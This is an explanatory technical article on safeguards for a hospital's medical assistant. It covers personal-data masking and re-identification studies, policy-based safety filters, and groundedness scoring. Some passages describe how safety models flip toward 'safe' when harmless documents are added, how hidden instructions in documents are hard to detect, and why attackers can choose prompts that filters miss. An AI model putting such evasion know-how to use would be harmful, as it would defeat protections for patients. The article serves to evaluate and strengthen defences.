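Cisco's detector had an advantage under the new labels because Cisco had trained it on labels that followed the same definitions. It still had the highest recall in nine of 14 comparisons under the original labels. The new labels are not clearly right, either. When the researchers had two large models judge a sample of the disputed AI4Privacy texts, their judgments matched the new labels only 68% and 72% of the time.

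### Other languages

Many of the hospital's patients may write in a language other than English. In OpenAI's tests where a clue came just before the personal data, Privacy Filter's recall was 96% in English, 79% in Hindi and 72% in Turkish.

Uppala found a far steeper drop, with an F1 of 0.03 for names in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Farsi. That test used general text rather than private messages, and even in English the score was only 0.40. Privacy Filter is meant to flag private people, not public figures, so it may have correctly ignored some of the names. OpenAI measured an F1 of 0.90 on synthetic texts full of private details in Russian, which uses nearly the same alphabet as Ukrainian. Neither result is good evidence of how well the software would handle a message from a Ukrainian patient.

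To find out, the hospital would have to label some of its own messages according to its own policy on what to remove. Those labels could also improve the detector. In Uppala's tests, XLM-RoBERTa overtook Privacy Filter after training on about 500 labelled examples of general synthetic text, or about 1,000 medical examples.

### Recall on the most sensitive data

A detector can score well overall but perform poorly on the data that would do most harm if it leaked. Vats and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow sorted the personal data in REDACT into three levels of sensitivity. The highest level covers health, allergies, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, criminal offences and birth dates. They tested five detectors, including GLiNER, a model that searches for whatever categories the developer names.

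| Detector | F1, any overlap | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Presidio's low recall isn't surprising, since most of its built-in rules detect names, places, dates and numbers in set formats. Privacy Filter's score of 0.57 is less impressive than it looks, because much of the score comes from a broad label for account numbers, and the tool still has trouble with categories such as religion.

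The two large language models did much better, but both still missed about a quarter of the most sensitive items. Vats and colleagues also caution that synthetic texts may state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real texts do. They found that people disagreed about sensitivity levels more than about anything else they checked.

Perfect recall at this level would create a different problem for the hospital. The application would remove the fact that Marlowe takes apixaban, because it is health information, and the model couldn't answer her question without it. The hospital has to send the medical facts and remove whatever connects them to her.

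### Why masked text can still identify someone

Removing a list of identifiers isn't enough to break that connection. A study from 2000 found that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Even if a detector perfectly removes Marlowe's name, birth date and record number, her message still says that she tunes church bells and spent the morning up a tower. If three people in the region tune bells, anyone who knows that has a one-in-three chance of guessing who wrote the message, and a neighbour who saw her climb the tower would know it was her.

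*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures this remaining risk. The researchers started from individual records in US census data, which contain no names. For each text, they chose five indirect identifiers, such as birth date, occupation and state, and looked for a record in which those details would very probably single out the right person. They added one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number, and had GPT-4.1 write a text that mentioned all six details, for example a transcript of a medical appointment.

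They ran 12 masking tools on the texts and had GPT-4.1 guess the six details from what remained. If it guessed the direct identifier, they counted the person as re-identified. If not, they used the census data to estimate the chance of picking the right person out of the US population from the details it had guessed correctly. A chance above 20%, which roughly means that fewer than five people share those details, also counted as re-identification.

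They repeated the test with the identifiers in non-standard forms, such as slang or odd formatting, and with texts that contained no direct identifiers and only hinted at the indirect ones. The table gives the percentage of people re-identified for three of the tools, and the average for all 12.

| Tool | Standard form | Non-standard form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% | 98% | 32% |
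| Azure's personal data detector | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

The researchers deliberately chose people who would be easy to identify, so these odds don't apply to an ordinary patient. When the identifiers were in standard form, the tools removed most of the direct ones, and most of the remaining risk came from indirect ones. In a separate test with no direct identifiers, the re-identification rate after masking with Presidio reached 60%.

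Non-standard forms also made direct identifiers harder to catch. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Malaysian data and added Privacy Filter. In Malaysian English, the re-identification rate after Privacy Filter was 18% for standard forms and 59% for non-standard ones. In Malay, it was 42% and 83%.

Azure had low figures, but it also often removed harmless text. In Malay, Presidio removed so much that little of the original wording remained, but attackers still re-identified 40% of people on average across the two forms. An assistant given that text might not be able to tell what the patient was asking.

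Krčo and colleagues also tested a method in which one language model tries to identify the person and another rewrites the text to prevent this, over several rounds. With standard forms, it cut re-identification to 2% when given the exact list of details to protect, but the rate was 56% with Presidio's general list. The hospital could add "occupation" to its list, but patients can also reveal who they are through details that nobody thought to include, such as having spent a morning up a particular tower.

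American health privacy law gives hospitals two ways to de-identify patient data. They can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and birth dates, which is called Safe Harbor, or have an expert assess and document the risk that patients could be identified. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats data as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, directly or indirectly. Text without direct identifiers generally remains personal data under that law, so a European hospital that masked Marlowe's name would still have to treat the rest of her message as her personal data.

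### Masking Marlowe's message

Privacy Filter would probably find Marlowe's name, birth date and record number in the form she typed them. It has no category for her trade, and OpenAI designed it to keep context that doesn't point strongly to one person. The words about bells and the tower would therefore almost certainly reach the provider.

Small changes in how a patient types could expose more personal data. In OpenAI's tests, recall was 67% for numbers spelled out in words and 63% for items with unusual spacing, so a number typed as "77 30 182" might be missed. Presidio could miss the name in "im edith marlowe" for the same reason as in "hey olivia".

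The hospital has a more reliable way to find Marlowe's own details. She has logged in, so the application can fetch her name, birth date and record number from the hospital's files and search her message for them, ignoring capitals and spaces. That would catch "edith marlowe" and "77 30 182". It wouldn't catch a misspelling or her daughter's name, so the hospital would still need a detector for the rest.

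OpenAI calls Privacy Filter "a redaction and data minimization aid, not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee". For medical and other sensitive uses, it advises organisations to test the software on their own kind of text and to keep a way for people to review the results. It warns of harm from both missed items, which can expose a patient, and unnecessary redactions, which can remove facts that someone needs.

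A pharmacist could review masked discharge notes before the hospital adds them to the assistant's document collection. Reviewing every message while the patient waits for an answer would be much harder.

### Using a large model as the detector

Large language models avoid many of these failures. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on REDACT's most sensitive data, and they also found 78% and 84% of partial identifiers, such as initials or the last digits of a number, while Presidio found 2%. On SPY's medical texts, Uppala measured an F1 of 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for Privacy Filter.

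They also work better in other languages. On RAT-Bench's standard identifiers, the re-identification rate after GPT-4.1 removed personal data was about 25% in English, Spanish and Chinese. After Presidio did so, it was 48% in English and 88% in Spanish. In Malaysian English, the rate with Claude Haiku 4.5 was 21% for standard forms and 24% for non-standard ones, a much smaller gap than with Privacy Filter.

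Large models don't have a uniform advantage. Privacy Filter beat GPT-4o on three of the six English datasets in Uppala's comparison, and GPT-4.1's failure rate on RAT-Bench more than doubled when the identifiers took non-standard forms. But for free text like Marlowe's, a large model is probably the best detector available.

It is also slower. Hsu and Berlin measured a typical delay of 20 milliseconds for Cisco's detector and 174 milliseconds for Privacy Filter on the same hardware. A large model that rewrites the text has to generate the new version token by token. IBM's engineers estimated a speed of 50 to 150 tokens per second on their hardware. At that speed, rewriting Marlowe's message of about 65 tokens would take 0.4 to 1.3 seconds, and rewriting a discharge note of 2,000 tokens would take 13 to 40 seconds. The hospital would therefore have to mask its notes in advance or have the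 model list the personal data instead of rewriting the text.

Hsu and Berlin suggest scanning every text with a small detector and sending only the suspicious ones to a larger, slower model. This saves time and money, but the larger model can't catch personal data in texts the detector doesn't flag.

More seriously, GPT-4.1 and Claude run on outside providers' machines, so if the hospital used one of them to mask Marlowe's message, it would first have to send her name to that provider. This could still make sense if the hospital had a suitable contract with that provider and wanted to keep her details from another.

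Otherwise, the hospital would have to run a large model itself. The only model Krčo and colleagues tested that is small enough to host easily was Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024. With Anthropic's prompt, it left 37% of people identifiable with standard forms and 72% with non-standard ones, only slightly better than Presidio. Newer open-weight models would probably do better. But a hospital that could run a model good enough to mask its patients' messages might also be able to answer them with that model, and then it wouldn't need to send them to an outside provider.

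## Screening requests and replies for prohibited content

Masking hides who is asking, but the hospital also has to decide which requests its assistant may answer and what its replies may contain. It will probably start with a written policy. Software can't apply a rule such as "the assistant must not help anyone harm themselves with medicines" until somebody turns it into a test.

### From a written policy to a score

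The policy's writers first divide it into categories and define each one, including borderline cases. Self-harm is a hard category for this hospital because patients ask about dangerous doses for different reasons. "How many of these is too many?" might come from Edith Marlowe, worried that she has taken her apixaban twice, or from someone considering self-harm. The writers have to specify in the definition what the check should do when a question could come from either.

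Next, people label examples. Clinicians might read a few thousand past messages and mark each one as inside or outside the category. If they often disagree about the same messages, the definition is probably too vague for a program to learn, and the hospital should rewrite it before collecting more labels. A training program then adjusts the classifier until it gives high scores to the messages marked as inside the category and low scores to the rest.

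The score is most useful if it behaves like a probability, so that about one in ten of the messages that score 0.10 really belong to the category. The hospital can then choose its threshold by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. For a message with score p, flagging does less harm on average than passing when:

p × (harm of a miss) > (1 − p) × (harm of a false alarm)

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the check should flag every message that scores above 1/51, or about 0.02. Most messages just above that threshold would be harmless. Flagging them is fine if a flag adds a crisis line's number to the answer, but not if it makes the assistant refuse, which could leave Marlowe not knowing whether she needs help. The harm of a false alarm depends on what the application does with a flag, so the hospital should choose that action before it sets the threshold.

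### Keyword lists, classifiers and safety models

A keyword list needs no training. Amer and colleagues point out that a program can enforce one exactly, in about as many steps as the text has characters. The list can also take some account of context, for example by blocking a word unless a certain other word immediately follows it. But if the hospital blocked every message containing "overdose", it would turn away a patient who asked "I took two by mistake, is that an overdose?" and miss anyone who described the same thing in other words.

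A small classifier is fast, and it can learn to recognize the first message as a call for help if the clinicians labelled enough messages like it. But its categories are fixed, so the hospital has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier if its policy changes.

A safety model such as Llama Guard reads the policy along with the message, so the hospital can change a category by editing a paragraph of the policy. The hospital still needs labelled messages to test whether the model follows the new wording. A model judge can also check messages against a policy. Developers also use model judges to grade the quality of replies, but a safety check only needs to determine whether a text breaks a rule.

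The same policy needs different tests for requests and replies. A request for a fatal dose is a warning sign, but a medicine leaflet should describe the symptoms of an overdose, so a self-harm filter designed for requests would flag many good leaflets. Replies are also hard to judge alone. "Yes, two is fine" could be correct or dangerous depending on the question, so a check on replies usually takes the request as input too.

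### Off-topic requests and hidden instructions

An off-topic filter, which can be a trained classifier or a model judge, compares a request with a description of what the assistant is for. The filter should look for a question the assistant can answer instead of scoring the average subject of the text. For example, part of Marlowe's message is about church bells, but she needs an answer about her tablet.

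A detector of hidden instructions checks a document for text intended to direct the model. This is difficult in a hospital because leaflets are full of instructions. The detector has to distinguish sentences meant for the patient, such as "Take the missed dose when you remember", from sentences meant for the model.

Some older kinds of software can avoid this problem by keeping commands and data apart when they run. Amer and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which contrasts attacks on such software with prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the leaflet as one text, so a detector has to infer from the wording which parts are meant for the model.

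### When harmless documents change the verdict

Retrieved documents can also affect a check designed to detect something else. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety models give the same verdict on a request when harmless documents accompany it. The models were three versions of Llama Guard and two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which received the same kind of classification prompt.

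The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets. For each request, they retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia and added them to it, as a RAG application would. Each safety model judged each request twice, once alone and once with the passages. They called a changed verdict a flip.

To test checks on replies, the researchers had eight language models answer the combined texts, which produced 54,179 replies. The safety models also judged each reply twice, with the only difference being whether the passages appeared beside the request. A further test used 1,569 harmless requests from two collections designed to identify filters that refuse too much.

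| What the safety models judged | Verdicts that flipped, on average | Flips from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10.9% | 72% |
| Harmless requests | About 14% | 33% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 8.4% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |

Most flips were towards "safe" for both kinds of request. This made the models worse at catching harmful requests and better at passing harmless ones. She and colleagues suggest that the safety models may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when extra text makes them less certain. They didn't test either explanation.

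The results behind these averages vary widely. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the harmful requests, and about nine in ten of those changes were for the worse, but it was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards on replies. The smaller OpenAI model was the second steadiest on harmful requests but the least steady on replies, where it changed its verdict about 15% of the time. A hospital therefore can't assume a model that works well on requests will do so on replies.

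A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. When the smaller OpenAI model checked replies, the flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Passages chosen at random also changed verdicts, although relevant ones tended to change slightly more. A different search method lowered the rates but did not eliminate the flips.

Two simple remedies helped little. Setting the larger OpenAI model to reason for longer cut its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on replies. Rewriting the prompts to tell the models to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for all five models on replies and for three on requests. But on requests, it also increased the share of flips that were for the worse in four of the five models.

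All of this can happen without an attacker. Suppose a patient in despair asks how many tablets would be fatal, and the application retrieves the overdose section of an accurate leaflet. A safety model that would have flagged the question alone might pass it when most of the text it checks is calm medical advice. The verdict could also change when the hospital replaces a leaflet, even if the check and its threshold stay the same.

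These rates probably don't apply to ordinary medication questions. The harmless requests came from collections full of borderline wording, and Marlowe's question about a missed tablet is much further from the threshold. Leaflets may also affect safety models differently than Wikipedia passages do. The hospital can test this without labelled data by running its check on past requests with and without the retrieved passages and counting how often the verdict changes. Clinicians can then read only the requests where it did.

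It can also avoid much of the problem by checking the request before adding any documents, and checking the documents separately for hidden instructions. For replies, the safety check can be given only the request and the reply, and a different check can compare the reply with the leaflet. The safety check then lacks some context. If the reply is "follow the dose in your discharge note", for example, its input doesn't include the dose the patient will take.

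### Vassilev's theorem

People who try to get past these filters often succeed. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that this will always be possible. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. In its announcement the following month, NIST quoted Vassilev as saying that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

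Vassilev starts from a policy that divides all possible prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one without changing what it asks for. Vassilev then defines a checker, which receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts if the statement is true and it can verify the proof. Vassilev uses this checker to represent every kind of guardrail.

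The main theorem is that for any checker, there is a true statement for which it accepts no proof. Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy".

The proof follows a 1974 argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who had found a new way to prove Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that no fixed, consistent set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Chaitin's version concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million copies of the letter "a", but printing a million random letters usually takes a program about as long as the text.

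Let x be a forbidden prompt and n a large number, say 1,000,000. The statement to prove is "every program that prints x is longer than n bits".

1. There are only finitely many programs of 1,000,000 bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true for some of them.
2. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, the program prints that prompt and stops.
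3. This search program is short. Most of it stays the same whatever n is, and writing down the number 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, the whole program takes 10,020.
4. Suppose the search stops and prints a prompt. The checker has then accepted a proof that no program of 1,000,000 bits or fewer can print that prompt. But a program of 10,020 bits has just printed it, which is a contradiction.
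5. So the search never stops, and the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any forbidden prompt. By the first step, the statement is true for some of them, so the checker misses a truth.

### Does the theorem apply to filters?

Chaitin's reasoning is sound, but Vassilev's conclusion about filters doesn't follow from it. The checker misses a truth about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt. A filter has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden, which doesn't require knowing that length. Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt" as an example of a statement for the checker, but the proof uses the statement about program length.

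Suppose the hospital forbids every message that contains the word "fentanyl", and its filter searches for that word. There are infinitely many such messages, so every step of the proof applies. The filter still catches every one of them, even though the checker can't prove that any of them needs a program longer than 1,000,000 bits.

The second step of the proof also has a problem. It searches through all forbidden prompts up to a given length, which a program can do only if it can already tell forbidden prompts from acceptable ones. Such a program would itself be a perfect filter. Chaitin's argument would still work if the program searched through all texts instead, but the result would then have nothing to do with the policy.

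A filter that blocks every prompt is another counterexample, because it is finite and no adversarial prompt gets past it. Such a filter is useless, and Vassilev's definition of alignment excludes it by requiring the system to process acceptable prompts. But the proof never uses that requirement. Any proof that filters must fail has to use it, because without it the filter that blocks everything succeeds.

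Vassilev also offers a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The proof has two cases. In the first, each forbidden prompt has a short program that prints it, so the statement about program length is false for all of them. The checker then correctly rejects every proof and misses no true statement, but Vassilev still counts this case as satisfying the theorem. The second case repeats the argument above and has the same gap. A maximum length also means that an exact filter for prompts exists in principle, as one does for replies.

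### Results about filters themselves

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Vassilev's proof. Other researchers have proved limits that do concern a filter's verdicts, but their proofs require extra conditions.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The filter must accept innocent prompts with high probability, so it can't block everything. The proof relies on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that some puzzles are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computing to solve, which means the model has time to solve puzzles that the filter can't.

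This assumption about speed is realistic, because developers choose small filters to keep delays and costs down. The language model in the proof is less realistic, because Ball and colleagues built it for the purpose, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. Their theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but it doesn't establish that a given filter fails on the model a hospital uses. Their similar result for replies holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it also concerns a specially built model and a measure of harm chosen to go with it.

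Amer and colleagues' theorem on exact guards also covers guards that only have to stop every forbidden output. If the policy is undecidable and the model can produce any text, such a guard must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. However, the model might almost never produce those outputs. Suppose someone lists a finite set of replies that covers 99.9% of what the model produces, and works out which of them are permitted. A guard that passes only those permitted replies stops every forbidden one and wrongly blocks a permitted reply less than 0.1% of the time. Building this guard is difficult because someone would have to judge every reply on the list.

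*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies a Chaitin-style argument to a gatekeeper that reads an AI agent's programs and decides which may run. Suppose the gatekeeper admits a program only when it has evidence that a computer can check, and never admits a forbidden one. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper with a rulebook n bits long must then mistakenly reject a permitted program about n bits long. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that ordinary programs rarely cause this problem, while an adversary can write one that does.

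A low error rate on ordinary messages is poor evidence of how well a filter stops attackers, who choose messages they expect it to miss. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the harm. If a fraction α of requests come from attackers, each attack succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the average loss per request is at least α × σ × λ. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a hospital's system comes from an attacker, half of those attacks succeed, and each success exposes one patient's record. The hospital then loses on average at least one record for every 20,000 requests, however well the filter handles everyone else's messages.

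### Testing, updates and limiting damage

Vassilev recommends that an organisation employ people to look constantly for prompts that defeat its filters, update the filters whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is good even though the theorem doesn't support it. According to NIST, Vassilev's goal is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

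Updates can also make a filter worse. A rule that blocks a newly discovered attack may also block harmless messages that resemble it, and each added rule increases this risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that guardrails can become too lax or too strict as models and the ways people use them change. After each update, the hospital should rerun its old tests on both ordinary patients' questions and known attacks. If the filter checks retrieved leaflets when deployed, the tests should include them too.

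The potential damage depends more on what the assistant can access than on the filter. Access rules at the search step, for example, keep other patients' notes away from the model, so an attacker who gets past every filter still can't extract them. Those rules don't help Marlowe with the ibuprofen sentence, which the hospital can catch only by comparing the reply with the leaflet.

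## Scoring whether a reply is supported by its sources

A groundedness check should flag the sentence "For your shoulder, ibuprofen is fine" because the leaflet passage that the assistant retrieved for Edith Marlowe doesn't mention painkillers.

### From a reply to a score

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, set out the procedure that many groundedness scores follow:

1. A language model splits the reply into short statements that each make one claim.
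2. The application finds the passages that could support each claim. Ragas simply uses everything the search retrieved.
3. A language model decides whether each claim follows from those passages. It writes a brief explanation and then answers yes or no.
4. The application divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

The reply to Marlowe has three sentences. A check that treats each sentence as one claim, as Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* typically does, would find two of the three claims supported and score the reply about 0.67. The unsupported claim is about combining two drugs. But the first sentence, "Take the missed tablet now and your next one at the usual time", contains two instructions. A check that counts them separately would find three of four claims supported and score the reply 0.75. If the hospital blocks replies that score below 0.7, Marlowe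 sees the advice about ibuprofen only if the check splits the first sentence.

Careless splitting can also change what a claim means. For example, dropping "Don't" from "Don't take two together" turns a warning into dangerous advice. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model keep negations, quantities and expressions of time. It also hides the source documents from the model at this step, so that they can't influence how it words the claims.

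Es and colleagues tested their Ragas score on 50 questions about recent events. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with the relevant Wikipedia text and once without it, and people chose the more faithful answer. The answer they chose also had the higher Ragas score 95% of the time. When ChatGPT instead rated each answer from 0 to 10, its ratings agreed with people's choices 72% of the time. The test was easy because the events were too recent for ChatGPT to know about, so it probably invented much of what it wrote without the text.

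Tools also differ in what they count against a reply. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) used a tool called DeepEval to score answers to 250 biomedical questions. Answers written from retrieved documents scored about 0.90 for faithfulness, while those written without documents scored 0.978 because, as Bal and Puhan explain, there was nothing for them to contradict. A score that counts only contradictions would give Marlowe's reply a perfect 1.0, since a passage that doesn't mention painkillers can't contradict advice about them.

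### What the average hides

Suppose the assistant writes Marlowe a longer reply with ten claims. Nine are harmless and come from the leaflet, such as what apixaban is for and how to swallow the tablet. The tenth is that ibuprofen is fine. This reply scores 0.9. A reply with eight claims from the leaflet and two friendly remarks about church towers would score 0.8. The formula ranks the first reply higher, even though its claim about ibuprofen could make Marlowe bleed and the second reply is harmless.

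Raising the threshold doesn't reliably keep out false claims. AWS suggests a high threshold for applications that can't tolerate much inaccuracy, such as a bank's customer service. But if a score averages over claims, a reply with one false claim can pass a threshold of 0.7 if it has four claims, 0.9 if it has ten, and 0.95 if it has twenty.

Yu and colleagues' system flags the whole reply if even one claim is unsupported, instead of using an average. This causes more false alarms. If a check has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each supported claim, independently of the others, it will flag about 18% of ten-claim replies in which every claim is supported.

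The strict rule also treats an unsupported remark about towers the same as an unsupported remark about ibuprofen. The hospital could instead block only replies that make unsupported claims about a dose or a combination of drugs, but its software would then have to recognise such claims. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a score for risky wording in medical replies, which gives explicit dosage changes more weight than general mentions of medication. The score is based on matching words and short phrases and doesn't assess whether the advice is correct. The hospital could use a similar score to choose which claims to check most strictly.

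The same problem arises when a hospital compares whole systems. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of 21 models, reports that models with equal accuracy can differ tenfold in how often they make catastrophic errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted clinically meaningful errors into medical answers, then scored the original and altered answers against written marking criteria. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was the same score for both versions.

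Weighting errors by severity helps, but good marks elsewhere can still offset a dangerous error. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) evaluates systems that assess cancer treatments, and the largest share of its score, 30%, depends on not approving unsupported therapies. By the formula alone, a system that approved every unsupported therapy could still score 70 out of 100 if it earned full marks on everything else. A hospital would do better to set a separate limit on the most dangerous kind of error.

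### Four ways to compare a claim with a passage

Suppose the hospital's search had also found the NHS page that tells apixaban patients to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it. The check would then have the evidence to reject the ibuprofen sentence, but whether it does depends on how it compares texts.

**Embedding similarity** is the quickest method. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The check computes the cosine similarity between the reply's embedding and each source passage's embedding, and uses the highest value as the score. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. However, a reply that contradicts a passage can also score high. For example, "ibuprofen is fine with apixaban" and "avoid ibuprofen with apixaban"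 are likely to score high because they are about the same subject and share most of their words.

**Entailment classifiers** are trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the NHS page and the claim about ibuprofen, a good classifier should give "contradicts" a high probability. To score a whole reply, the application can find each sentence's highest entailment probability across the passages and use the lowest of these as the reply's score. If Marlowe's three sentences scored 0.97, 0.94 and 0.03, the reply would score 0.03, whereas an average would give 0.65.

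**Token-level detectors** mark the unsupported words in a reply, much as Privacy Filter marks personal data. LettuceDetect, for example, is a small model trained on labelled replies. It might highlight "ibuprofen is fine", which shows a pharmacist which words to check, but it doesn't identify the sentence on the NHS page that contradicts them.

**Model judges** receive the passages and the reply with an instruction to look for unsupported claims. A judge can check the whole reply at once or one claim at a time, and it can also give its evidence.

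Some detectors work without a source. SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the same question several more times and measures whether the new answers agree with the original. Invented details tend to vary from one answer to the next. But if the model wrongly treats ibuprofen as safe every time, the answers will agree and the check will pass them.

### Checking claims one at a time

RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' system, uses a model to judge each claim. It divides the source into overlapping chunks, by default 25 sentences long with 10 shared between neighbours. The model compares the claim with each chunk and labels it entailed, contradicted or not in the context. If any chunk contradicts the claim, the provisional label is "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting chunk is enough for "entailed".

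The judge then checks the claim again against the full text, using the provisional result as a hint about where to look. This catches evidence spread across the text. If one part of a leaflet tells patients to avoid anti-inflammatory painkillers and a distant part lists ibuprofen among them, only the two chunks together entail "avoid ibuprofen".

Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART on new labels for RAGTruth, a widely used 2024 collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that six language models wrote from supplied documents. The original annotators had missed many unsupported passages. They marked 86 in a sample of 408 texts, while a later team marked 865 in the same sample. In one case they missed, the source described an illness that affected 100 people (95 passengers and five crew), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew".

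The relabelled sample is called RAGTruth++. Yu and colleagues also relabelled the full test set and named the result RAGTruth-Enhance. The table gives precision, then recall, for whole replies.

| Detector | Method | RAGTruth++ | RAGTruth-Enhance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | Judge, claim by claim | 0.845 / 0.718 | 0.781 / 0.920 |
| GPT-4o mini | Judge, one prompt | 0.861 / 0.630 | Not reported |
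| Vectara | Commercial consistency score | 1.000 / 0.269 | 0.894 / 0.608 |
| LettuceDetect | Token-level detector | 0.921 / 0.233 | 0.907 / 0.545 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement between answers | 0.843 / 0.143 | 1.000 / 0.167 |

Vectara and LettuceDetect were usually right when they flagged a reply, but on RAGTruth++ they missed about three-quarters of the unsupported ones. RT4CHART's F1 there was 0.776, compared with 0.424 for Vectara, the best of the competing detectors. Most of that gain seems to come from RT4CHART's judge model, GPT-4o mini, rather than its elaborate procedure, since a single prompt to the same model reached 0.727.

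The procedure helped much more with finding the error within the reply. RT4CHART scored an F1 of 0.404, compared with 0.081 for the single prompt, based on how far the flagged text overlapped with the text that people had marked. This could save a lot of reading for a pharmacist who has to correct flagged replies. The full procedure cost about one US cent per reply.

Switching the judge to GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, raised RT4CHART's recall to 0.98 on RAGTruth++ and 0.99 on RAGTruth-Enhance. But its precision on RAGTruth-Enhance fell to 0.66, so about a third of its alarms there were false.

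The RAGTruth-Enhance results may also overstate the accuracy of detectors that use language models. To save time, Yu and colleagues used a language model to flag texts where its output differed from the original labels, and people reviewed only those. Errors that both the original annotators and the language model missed are still unlabelled, and a detector built on a similar model would probably miss them too. However, the researchers checked 70 of the unreviewed texts and found more than 98% of the labels correct.

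### When similarity can't find the error

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured how badly similarity scores can fail. Sinha gave equal weight to embedding similarity, an entailment score, and the share of words in the answer with no close match in the documents. For each dataset, Sinha then applied a statistical method called conformal prediction to a sample of wrong answers to set a threshold that would catch about 95% of errors.

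For one dataset, Sinha made wrong answers by swapping answers between questions. The check caught 96% of them and flagged no correct answers. Sinha then tested the check on HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with wrong ones that ChatGPT wrote. It caught 95% of the wrong answers but also flagged every correct one.

The average scores explain why. A higher score means a more suspicious answer. The swapped answers averaged 0.49 and the correct ones 0.11, so a threshold of 0.47 separated them. On HaluEval, the wrong answers averaged 0.33 and the correct ones 0.30. To catch 95% of the wrong answers, Sinha had to lower the threshold to 0.06, which flagged every correct answer too.

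The result wasn't peculiar to one embedding model or to HaluEval. On RAGTruth, the check wrongly flagged 88% of supported texts, and on a set of biographies by the older model GPT-3, it flagged 50%. Sinha also tried other methods on HaluEval:

| Method | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 95% | 100% |
| Two entailment classifiers combined | 93% | 57% |
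| Sinha's combined score, less strict threshold | 67% | About 78% (estimate) |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 67% | 7% |

Sinha's abstract calls the judge GPT-4, but the model was GPT-4o mini with a short prompt. The judge did far better than similarity at the same catch rate. But it missed a third of the errors, so the 7% figure doesn't show that a judge can meet the 95% requirement. Sinha didn't measure how many correct answers the judge would flag if it had to catch 95% of errors.

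Entailment classifiers did better than embeddings, but the results depended on the model. At a 94% catch rate, a single older classifier flagged every correct answer, while the combined pair flagged 57% of them. Even 57% would make the check useless for the hospital, since it would hold back most of the correct advice.

### Errors written to order

Sinha describes the HaluEval errors as real, in contrast to the swapped answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that HaluEval's makers prompted a model to write wrong answers. Such deliberate errors may differ from those a model makes while trying to answer correctly.

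They can also contain accidental clues. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones in HaluEval and three other collections. In those other three, guessing that the longer of two answers is the wrong one would be right about two-thirds of the time. A detector can learn such a clue without learning to compare an answer with its source.

Chen and colleagues, who work mostly at Amazon, built a benchmark called TRIVIA+ containing 3,224 answers by three language models to questions about supplied documents. The models made the errors in these answers without being asked to. Up to six people labelled each sentence, and an answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence was unsupported. About 35% of the answers were unfaithful.

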